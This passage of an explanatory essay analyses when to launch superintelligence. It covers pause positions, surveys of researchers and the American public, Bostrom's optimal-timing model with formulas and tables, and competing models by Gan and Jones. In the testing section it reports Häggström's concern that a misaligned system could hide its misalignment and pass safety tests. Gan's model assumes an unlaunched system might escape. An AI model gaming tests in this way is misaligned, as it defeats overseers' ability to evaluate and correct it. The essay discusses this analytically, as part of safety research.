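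Pacing limits how fast AI improves, whereas the 5 percent case concerns whether to launch a finished system. The two are compatible, since someone could support pacing to give safety researchers time to reduce the risk before anyone has a system to launch. Supporters of pacing and of "as soon as possible but safely" would disagree if the safety work finished early, because the second group would then want to speed up again.

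Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes a longer delay, until 2040, because it believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A target date is easier to check than a level of risk. Taken literally, though, it would keep the world waiting seven years if researchers had solved the safety problems by 2033, and it would give no reason to launch in 2040 if they hadn't solved them by then.

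"Not until proven safe" resembles the safety-first reading but puts the burden of proof on the developer. A safety-first developer with a 3 percent limit could launch after a year based on its own best estimate. Someone who demands proof would want evidence that outsiders accept. Nobody can currently supply that evidence, so for now the demand amounts to a pause of unknown length.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier models at a November 2026 panel. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Supporters of "as soon as possible but safely" also have to face the question of what enforcement would take, since any condition on launching is useless if another developer can ignore it.

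Supporters of a ban would refuse to launch at 5 percent or 3 percent, and perhaps at any figure. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines two of these positions by pausing advanced AI until a new regulator has set safety rules and permanently prohibiting AI that can surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. But the best-known advocates of a ban may not want it to last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, yet Bostrom reads them as favoring superintelligence after a very long delay, with genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. On that reading, they differ from a strict safety-first supporter mainly in how long they think safety will take.

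### What AI researchers want

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey and analyzed 4,260 responses. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 29 percent thought AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about 40 percent thought it should not. The remaining 30 percent or so took neither side. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development.

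The 29 percent are not the same group as the supporters of "as soon as possible but safely". Some of them may want speed regardless of safety, and a researcher who wants superintelligence as soon as it is safe might have sided with the 40 percent, because "as quickly as possible" sounds like cutting corners. The question was also about AI in general, which includes medical imaging and translation. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their biggest worry, only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. Most of those who opposed maximum speed were probably not thinking about a superintelligence that kills everyone.

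Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence answered a question closer to "as soon as possible but safely." O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 percent of 475 respondents gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly. This shows strong support for some condition on development. But respondents had to choose between the two goals, so someone who wanted AGI both quickly and with an acceptable risk could not express both preferences.

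Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey asked AI researchers what pace of AI progress they preferred, on a scale from "much slower" to "much faster". About 35 percent wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted faster progress and 27 percent preferred the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Three times as many researchers chose "much faster" (15.6 percent) as chose "much slower".

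Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey published in the autumn of 2026 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The figure needs some caution because the article is a secondhand account. It is also only loosely comparable with earlier surveys, because a researcher can want slower frontier models and faster progress in the rest of the field. Still, a real shift would not be surprising, because the UCL researchers collected their answers before the first reasoning models came out and two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

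### What the American public wants

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026. In each, a majority of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Asked in | Too slow, or speed up | About right, or keep the pace | Too fast, or slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 6% | 33% | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September | 7% | 37% | 55% |
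| Quinnipiac | September | 5% | 14% | 77% |
| AP-NORC | September | 8% | 27% | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov | October | 1% | 21% | 71% |

None of the pollsters offered "fast but safe" as an answer. Four asked only about speed. Quinnipiac came closest, because respondents could say that companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated". But its answers in favor of the current pace or a faster one had no safety condition.

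The missing answer makes the results hard to interpret. A voter who wants superintelligence but thinks companies are neglecting safety and a voter who never wants it would both tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, though only the first might support a launch in 2030. We therefore can't infer from the 64 percent how many Americans reject "as soon as possible but safely".

Support for stopping AI development seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. CBS found 12 percent for stopping development and 43 percent for slowing it, and concluded in *Will AI harm humans?* that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. About a week later, Quinnipiac found 30 percent for stopping and 47 percent for slowing. The gap in support for stopping is too large for sampling error to explain. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which sounds more alarming than CBS's "research and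 development", and it offered a temporary stop. Some people who chose to stop until companies can evaluate safety may be supporters of AI development who put safety first and want it to resume as soon as possible.

Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, and 68 percent supported it, Common Dreams reports. But voters had to judge the temporary pause and the permanent ban on superintelligence together, so those who liked the pause but not the ban couldn't say so.

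Americans' priorities are a better hint that many want both speed and safety. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If the same people rated both goals, at least three in ten must have rated both highly. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). However, people can value innovation without wanting speed or superintelligence.

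*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal online survey, shows how pollsters could ask about conditions. Its many options include never building AGI, pausing now only if the whole world does, and pausing if unemployment passes 20 percent or AI causes a major disaster. In a national poll, one more answer would be enough, such as "develop powerful AI as fast as possible, but release it only after independent tests show that it is safe".

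## A model of the best time to launch

A developer that accepts some risk to avoid some delay still has to work out how long to wait. Bostrom does this by building a model from the comparison with heart surgery. A patient choosing the date of a dangerous operation would ask how likely the illness is to kill them first, how much longer and better they would live afterwards, whether a more skillful surgeon might become available, and how much risk they are willing to accept. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quantifies each of these factors for humanity as a whole, with further safety research corresponding to the more skillful surgeon.

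The model counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Häggström rejects this restriction in *Full speed ahead!* because he also cares about later generations.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model has only two options, to launch today or never. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly death rate at about 0.07 percent, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

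If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That exceeds 40 years if *x* is below about 97 percent. The cutoff depends on how much life the launch adds. If superintelligence cured some diseases but did not slow aging, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the cutoff would fall to 33 percent.

In reply to a reader, Bostrom said that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on this basis could be highly misleading, because the calculation shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. It also compares launching today with never launching, which is the least attractive alternative, rather than with launching later. Similarly, a patient who faces a 90 percent chance of dying in surgery should first find out whether the odds will be better next year.

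### Adding time

To include waiting, the model needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today.
- g is the safety progress rate, the fraction by which a year of safety work cuts that probability.

The formulas use r = −ln(1 − g), which expresses the same progress as a continuous rate. After t years, the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt). If g is 10 percent, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two.

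If the launch happens after t years, a person alive today can expect to live this many more years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it works and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting raises the chance that the launch works but lowers the chance of being there to benefit. Expected life is longest when

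t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

If a developer starts with a 50 percent risk and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. In the model, about a fifth of the people alive today would die during that time, but expected remaining life would still rise from 700 years to about 910. With a starting risk of 20 percent and the same rate of progress, the wait is only 0.7 years. If safety work instead cut that risk by 50 percent a year, the wait would lengthen to 2.6 years, because each year of waiting would reduce the risk by much more.

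### When a system is safe enough

The formula contains a simpler rule. Measure everything as a share of the 1,400-year prize, and let p be the current risk. Waiting one more year costs m₀(1 − p), the chance of dying in that year times the chance that the launch would have worked. It gains rp, the amount by which the risk falls, plus m₁, since the extra year of ordinary life is itself 1/1400 of the prize. Cost and gain are equal when

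p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The developer should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. The level doesn't depend on the starting risk. If progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, a developer that starts at 50 percent waits 9.4 years and one that starts at 95 percent waits 15.5 years, but both launch when the risk is down to 19 percent.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 20% risk |
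|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 12 months | 10 months |

In this model, a system is safe enough to launch when waiting longer would lose more life than it saves. Both very fast and very slow progress in safety favor an early launch. When progress is very fast, the risk reaches a low level within a year or two, and there is no reason to wait longer. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the launch gets hardly any safer. The best wait is longest at rates in between. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait peaks at about 9.6 years when progress is around 8 percent a year. Below about 2.3 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately.

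If safety research is going slowly, a safety-first developer waits longer, perhaps forever, while the developer in the model gives up on improvement and launches at a risk of 50 or 60 percent. The two agree only when progress is fast enough to bring the risk down to a level both can accept.

There are some long waits at extreme risks. With a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the formula gives 31 years. (The table in Bostrom's paper has 14.3 for this case, an error that a reader found by recomputing it.)

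Rerunning the model every year doesn't postpone the launch forever, because the risk falls between runs. Another reader had worried that it would, since people would still have 40 years left to live at each rerun and the answer would be the same. A developer that starts at a 50 percent risk and reruns the model after a year will find a risk of 45 percent and a remaining wait of 8.4 years, exactly one year less than before.

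However, the best date is often only slightly better than the dates around it. With 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, launching today gives 1,120 years of expected life, and waiting the ideal eight months gives 1,121. Waiting five years gives about 1,094, only 2 percent less, and lowers the risk to 12 percent. The reader who found the error calculated that someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected life could wait eleven years, when the risk would be about 6 percent. So even a small reason outside the model to prefer a lower risk can move the best date by years.

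### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three things that people care about besides how long they live. The table gives the best wait after each addition.

| What counts | 50% risk, 10% progress | 20% risk, 10% progress | 20% risk, 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 11.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
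| Life is also twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | None | 1.9 years |
| People also dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

*Discounting* here means caring less about a year of life simply because it is further off. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years after a launch are worth about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years without one are worth 18. Life after a launch is then worth less than twice an ordinary life instead of 35 times as much, so the developer has reason to be more careful. Discounting changes the waits only modestly, but it lowers the cutoff for choosing between launching now and never launching from 97 percent to 44 percent.

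A better life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching earlier, since people would want to reach it sooner. With 3 percent discounting and 10 percent safety progress, the developer launches at a 25 percent risk if life will be twice as good and at a 32 percent risk if it will be ten times as good. The risk at launch never exceeds 34 percent, however good life might become, because a better life makes it more important both to live until the launch and for the launch to succeed.

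Impatience can therefore either lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If life after the launch is only longer, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait in the first column from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life is also twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life now.

*Risk aversion* is part of the model because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, under which a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip, since half of 1.7 is less than 1. This lengthens the waits in the table by between five months and a little under two years.

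This may understate how cautious people are. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey about gambles of this kind. The health-economics figure comes from studies of how people value different lengths of life, which is very different from a choice that might kill everyone they know.

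### Who gains most from an early launch

The 2.5 percent death rate is an average, and individual rates vary widely. Replacing m₀ in the formula with one person's death rate gives the risk at which that person should want to launch. At 10 percent safety progress, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying of illness within the year would launch at a risk of about 50 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. For now, that person would gain nothing from an earlier launch and should want to wait as long as the risk keeps falling.

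Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. If a government accepts this view, the best launch date for everyone moves earlier.

Bostrom thinks this argument holds even though poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Because poor countries have younger populations, the gap is smaller when you count the years people have left, but there is still a gap.

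The main opposing view is that a life is complete at about seventy and more years add little. If so, the old have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose decades, so the launch should come considerably later. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from the frailty and loneliness of old age today, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

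The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, even in poor health. But it also shows that they refused to give up time for better health, so it's hardly evidence that sick people are eager to gamble. The argument from poverty works only if poor people would get the treatments.

### Why a short, late pause does well

The model so far assumes that safety work cuts the risk by the same percentage every year. Bostrom expects progress to depend on what researchers have available to study, so he divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system capable enough to launch. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that.

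In Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2 they have the real thing. They can run it in a confined setting, look for ways it fails while slowly increasing its capabilities, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, which then slows as researchers use up the easy gains. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists, and the pause goes like this:

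| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly safety progress | Launch when risk is at or below | Risk at the end, from 20% | Risk at the end, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid | 3.6 months | 70% | 2% | 14% | 35% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 8% | 10% | 26% |
| Slower | 5 years | 5% | 32% | 8% | 20% |
| Very slow | No end | 2% | 54% | – | – |

The fourth column applies the rule for "safe enough" to each stage. Bostrom's calculation also includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion, but in this scenario the simple rule gives the same pauses.

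A system that starts at 50 percent risk is down to 35 percent after 3.6 months. That is far above 8 percent, the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile, so the pause continues. A year later the risk is 26 percent. Progress then drops to 5 percent a year, which raises the threshold from 8 to 32 percent, so the developer should launch at that point, after 1.3 years. A system that starts at 20 percent also waits 1.3 years, one that starts at 5 percent waits 3.6 months, and one that starts at 80 percent waits 6.3 years.

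Most of these pauses end exactly when one stage gives way to the next, so their lengths come almost directly from Bostrom's guesses about how long the fast stage lasts. He offers the stages as an illustration and doesn't base them on measurements. If the fast stage lasted three years instead of one, the pause for a system that started at 50 percent would be 3.3 years. The more dependable conclusion is that it's best to pause while safety research is going fastest and end the pause when it slows down.

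This reasoning also supports hurrying through Phase 1. Suppose a capable system would normally take ten years to arrive, safety work during that time would cut the risk by 5 percent a year, and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk. If the developer could have the system today, Bostrom's best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch. Compared with the normal wait and the same pause, the launch would come ten years sooner, at a risk of 26 percent instead of 16. The ten years of Phase 1 cut the risk by less than the 1.3-year pause does.

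That plan assumes that the only harm from rushing is the loss of the safety research that Phase 1 would have included. If rushing also makes the system harder to understand or control, p₀ goes up, and the model has no term for that effect.

A late pause is also hard to time. In *Import AI 445*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark says critics might compare Bostrom's advice to telling someone to catch a falling knife, where reaching too early hurts and reaching too late misses it. Nearly finished systems might also make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, which Bostrom gives as a reason to keep the pause short. If the death rate doubled when such systems arrived, the best pause starting from a 20 percent risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

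### Letting tests decide

The earlier versions of the model assume that the developer knows the risk exactly, which no real developer will. In the last version, the developer considers seven initial risks equally likely: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. The developer runs a safety test each time its work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk.

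The first test comes after about two months of rapid progress. By then the seven possible risks have each fallen by a fifth, and their average is 40 percent. If the system passes, the developer's estimate drops to 24 percent, because the dangerous possibilities become less likely. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64 percent. The developer therefore learns a lot from one test about whether the system is very dangerous, but little about finer differences, since a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk eight times in ten.

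With tests available, the best plan is a rule covering every possible set of results instead of a fixed date. The developer launches after enough passes and keeps working after failures. In the scenario from the table above, the average wait ranges from 1.4 years for a system whose risk started at 1 percent to 8.9 years for one that started at 99 percent. A developer that *knew* its system started at 1 percent would launch at once, so the 1.4-year wait is due to not knowing the starting risk.

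Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait, and they can lower or raise the risk at launch. In that scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 23 percent to 21. In a second scenario, where safety work continues at 10 percent a year in the third stage, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15 percent to 17. The developer gains in the second scenario because it no longer delays the launch of a system that keeps passing.

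All these gains are small, at most 3.6 percent of the value the model assigns to people's lives. Bostrom attributes this partly to the crude, infrequent tests he assumed. Real tests could also show researchers what to fix. He adds that testing is worthless unless the people in charge are willing to let a bad result delay the launch.

In the model, though, a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger, which is an optimistic assumption. Häggström, responding to a podcast remark by Dario Amodei, points out that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and that research, some of it from Anthropic, suggests such awareness is beginning to appear in current systems. A system that behaved well whenever it recognized a test would keep passing, and the developer would grow more confident with each test and launch earlier than it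 would have without testing.

### Assumptions that change the answer

The constant death rate may be the model's most important simplification. If people have 40 years left on average, a constant rate means that 2.5 percent die every year, or about 200 million in the first year. The true figure is about 62 million, or 0.75 percent of the population, because most people alive today are decades away from old age. The model is right about the average years remaining but overstates deaths during a short wait more than threefold.

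The rule for "safe enough" still works with the true rate, and gives much lower risks:

| Yearly safety progress | Launch at or below, with a 2.5% death rate | Launch at or below, with a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

From a 20 percent risk, the wait at 50 percent progress goes from 2.6 years to a little over four. At 10 percent progress, it goes from eight months to about a decade. (The death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction gets smaller for longer waits.)

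The correction also weakens the case for hurrying through Phase 1. In the earlier example, rushing gives people a 74 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, leaving aside deaths during the pause that both plans include. Taking the normal ten years gives them a 66 percent chance at the model's death rate but 78 percent at today's actual rate, which makes the slower plan better. It is also better for someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year, because the ten extra years of ordinary life come first and so are discounted least.

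**The model assumes that life extension arrives at once**, with the death rate dropping on the day of the launch. Bostrom expects medical advances from AI just short of AGI to take a long time, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. A similar delay after the launch would hardly change the best date, because it would follow the launch whenever that happened. If treatments took ten years to arrive, the prize would shrink from 1,400 years to about 1,100, but the developer at 10 percent progress would still launch at a risk of between 18 and 19 percent.

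Unequal access matters far more, and average remaining life doesn't show it. If only a tenth of people ever got the treatments and everyone else lived as before, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching today would still be better on average than never launching, as long as the risk was below 77 percent. But nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. Several readers raised objections like this. Bostrom's paper discusses who gains from an early date, but it sets aside the question of who gets the benefits.

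The best time to launch also depends on the size of the benefit. If people could expect to live 60 years after a launch instead of 1,400, the developer at 10 percent progress would have to reduce the risk to 6 percent before launching, even with the model's high death rate.

**No life extension without superintelligence.** If ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, could slow aging, waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait fifty years for a very safe launch, with a smaller risk of dying than they now face over ten. He also calculates the effect of the death rate falling to 1/1400 as soon as a capable system exists. In the scenario from the table of stages, the pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the risk starts at 50 percent, and from 6.3 years to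 18 if it starts at 80 percent.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. One reader objected that the paper should have treated medical progress as thoroughly as the rate of safety progress, because a good chance of a breakthrough within thirty years would change the advice for most people under fifty. Bostrom told another reader that longevity research has been slow so far, but advanced AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence. He takes this as a further reason to pause as late as possible.

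**A known rate of safety progress.** In the model, the rate can change from stage to stage, but the developer always knows it in advance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. This makes the rule hard to use. A developer with a 15 percent risk should launch today if its safety work will cut the risk by 10 percent a year, but wait about two years if it will cut the risk by 50 percent a year, and it may have to wait to find out which rate is right.

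**A single launch.** Bostrom expects his conclusions to carry over to more gradual launches, but Gan's model suggests that one of them might not. In that model, a company faces some danger every month it runs a powerful system and a separate danger each time it moves to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second kind.

This makes a late pause less attractive. Suppose that a finished but unlaunched system has a 0.5 percent chance each month of escaping and causing the catastrophe anyway. Over a pause of 1.3 years, that adds up to about 7.5 percent. Bostrom's pause was meant to cut the risk from 20 percent to about 10 percent. Including the danger during the pause brings the total to 17 percent, which removes most of the benefit.

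Gan also examines doing the safety research *earlier*. The company first devotes all its computing power to safety, then develops its systems along the original path, up to a year late. Because its computing power has grown by then, it can follow that path with a smaller share and use the rest for more safety work. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75 percent figure, so these results are no more certain than Bostrom's.

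Gan accepts Bostrom's point that later research may achieve more per month because it has better systems to study. But later research can't protect anyone from systems the company ran before that research began. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends on how dangerous a powerful system is while it is still inside the company, a danger that Bostrom's model sets at zero.

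## Whether future generations change the answer

Bostrom's launch model uses the *person-affecting view*, which judges a policy only by what it does for people who are already alive. The *impersonal view* also counts everyone who might live later, including people who will exist only if humanity survives. On that view, the loss from a launch that killed everyone would be far greater than eight billion lives.

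The choice between the two views can move the best launch date by decades. If a developer's system has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent a year, the developer should wait about eight months when only existing people count. A similar model that counts future generations gives a wait of 29 years. That difference is roughly as large as the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the LEAP experts', and it would remain even if the forecasters agreed.

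### One percentage point or ten million years

The best-known argument from the impersonal view begins as an argument for speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. It has about 10 trillion stars, and he supposed that an advanced civilization could support 10 billion people around each. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling the stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if the inhabitants were minds running on computers.

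But extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay would lose only the first few. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion, a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction would lose as many lives, on average, as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who count every possible life should focus on reducing that risk and hardly worry about speed.

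The two views therefore differ greatly on how much a year's wait must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. If only the deaths of existing people count, the wait must cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If future generations also count, then on the figures above a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

The argument doesn't support giving up on superintelligence, though. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become. If settling other star systems requires superintelligence, humanity would lose almost as much from a permanent ban as from extinction.

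The 2003 paper also has a short section on the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see the benefits of advanced technology, existing people would each lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a terrible loss but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some people alive today might see those benefits, they could lose much more from extinction, but also from delay. Bostrom wrote that people who hold this view must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 paper works out that balance, so it develops his earlier position more than it reverses it.

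### A launch threshold for humanity

Waiting is risky even on the impersonal view, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity in the meantime. As Bostrom summarizes it, a 2021 model by Binder compares this background risk, which builds up every year, with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The model assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk and that the only goal is for humanity to reach that point.

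Let L be the yearly background risk and p(t) the risk of a launch after t years. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

S(t) = e^(−Lt) × (1 − p(t))

As in Bostrom's model, the time to launch is when waiting a little longer would cost as much as it gains. The cost is now L(1 − p) and the gain is rp, where r is again the continuous rate of safety progress, so the threshold is

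p = L / (L + r)

With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 0.9 percent. At the same rate of progress, the threshold for existing people is about 19 percent.

The two rules have almost the same form but include different dangers during the wait. For existing people, the danger is each person's chance of dying from any cause, which is 2.5 percent a year in Bostrom's model. On the impersonal view, it is the chance that humanity dies out. Deaths from old age don't add to that chance, because new generations replace the people who die.

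| Yearly safety progress | Threshold, existing people only | Threshold, all generations | Wait from 20% risk, existing people only | Wait from 20% risk, all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 9% | None | 79 years |
| 5% | 32% | 1.9% | None | 46 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.9% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.14% | 2.6 years | 7 years |

At today's rate of 62 million deaths a year, the longer wait would mean about 1.8 billion deaths over the 29 years. But it would raise humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 81 to 96 percent.

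All these figures are illustrative, and the background risk is little more than a guess. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also puts today's risk at about 0.1 percent a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, the threshold for 10 percent progress would be nearly 9 percent, and if it were 0.01 percent a year, the threshold would be 0.1 percent. History helps us estimate only the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids, which the paper cites as less than one in 870,000 a year. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from human technology, for which there is no long record.

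The person-affecting threshold is uncertain too. It falls from 19 percent to 6 percent with today's death rate instead of the model's. This narrows the gap between the views' thresholds, but they still differ by more than a factor of six.

The impersonal rule also changes Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. In his four-stage pause scenario, a system that starts at 20 percent risk should launch after 1.3 years. With the impersonal threshold, the same stages give a pause of about 33 years, most of it in the last stage, when safety work cuts the risk by only 2 percent a year. Hurrying to build the system also stops making sense, because research cuts the risk faster before the system exists, by 5 percent a year, than it does in that last stage.

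### How much future there is to lose

The argument in *Astronomical Waste* depends on humanity having an extremely long future, an assumption the philosopher David Thorstad has questioned. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, a high risk of extinction makes preventing a catastrophe more urgent, but it also makes later centuries less valuable, because humanity may not live to see them. Surviving one period of high risk gains little if many more follow.

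If humanity faced a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year, forever, it could expect to last about 1,000 years. Avoiding one percentage point of risk today would then be worth ten years of that future, compared with the ten million years in Bostrom's calculation. Reducing the risk would still matter a lot, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

The impersonal case for extreme caution is therefore strongest if humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", after which the yearly risk falls close to zero. Binder's model assumes that a successful launch reduces the risk this much. A superintelligence might, for instance, stop any new pandemic before it spreads. If it only halved the background risk, the launch threshold would fall from 0.9 percent to about 0.5 percent, because success would be worth less compared with going on as before. But there would also be much less future to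 protect, so getting the date wrong would matter far less.

### Risking extinction for growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for higher living standards. In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, and society has to decide when to switch it off. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, while they have more to lose by dying. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. In this model, society should stop the AI when that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

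The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but would carry a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Most people would probably find that a terrible deal. Economists often use curves that flatten out as consumption rises. On one of these, a year of life today has a value of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The best choice is then to stop the AI after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the best choice on every curve is never to switch the AI on.

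In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once and can either adopt AI or do without it forever. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| What AI brings | Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

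On the flatter curves, people should accept a much larger risk for longer lives than for unlimited wealth. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both affect the chance of staying alive, whereas each extra dollar adds less well-being than the last. This supports Bostrom's choice to base his case on medicine. It also means that people should accept very little risk to build an AI that would make everyone rich but not slow aging.

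Jones's calculation includes people born later but gives less weight to the distant future. Giving that future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2 if AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30 to 91 percent. This is because the calculation adds up everyone's well-being, and with the same number of births, longer lives mean a larger population in every future generation.

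That is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because the two papers compare different choices. Jones compares adopting AI at a fixed risk with never adopting it, while Bostrom compares advancing quickly with advancing safely. Someone who counts future generations can accept a large risk if the only alternative is to lose the benefits forever, but almost no risk if the alternative is a safer launch later. Jones agrees that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and says that calculations like his apply from then on. In a paper also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause and growth from sources other than AI.

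### Could faster growth make humanity safer?

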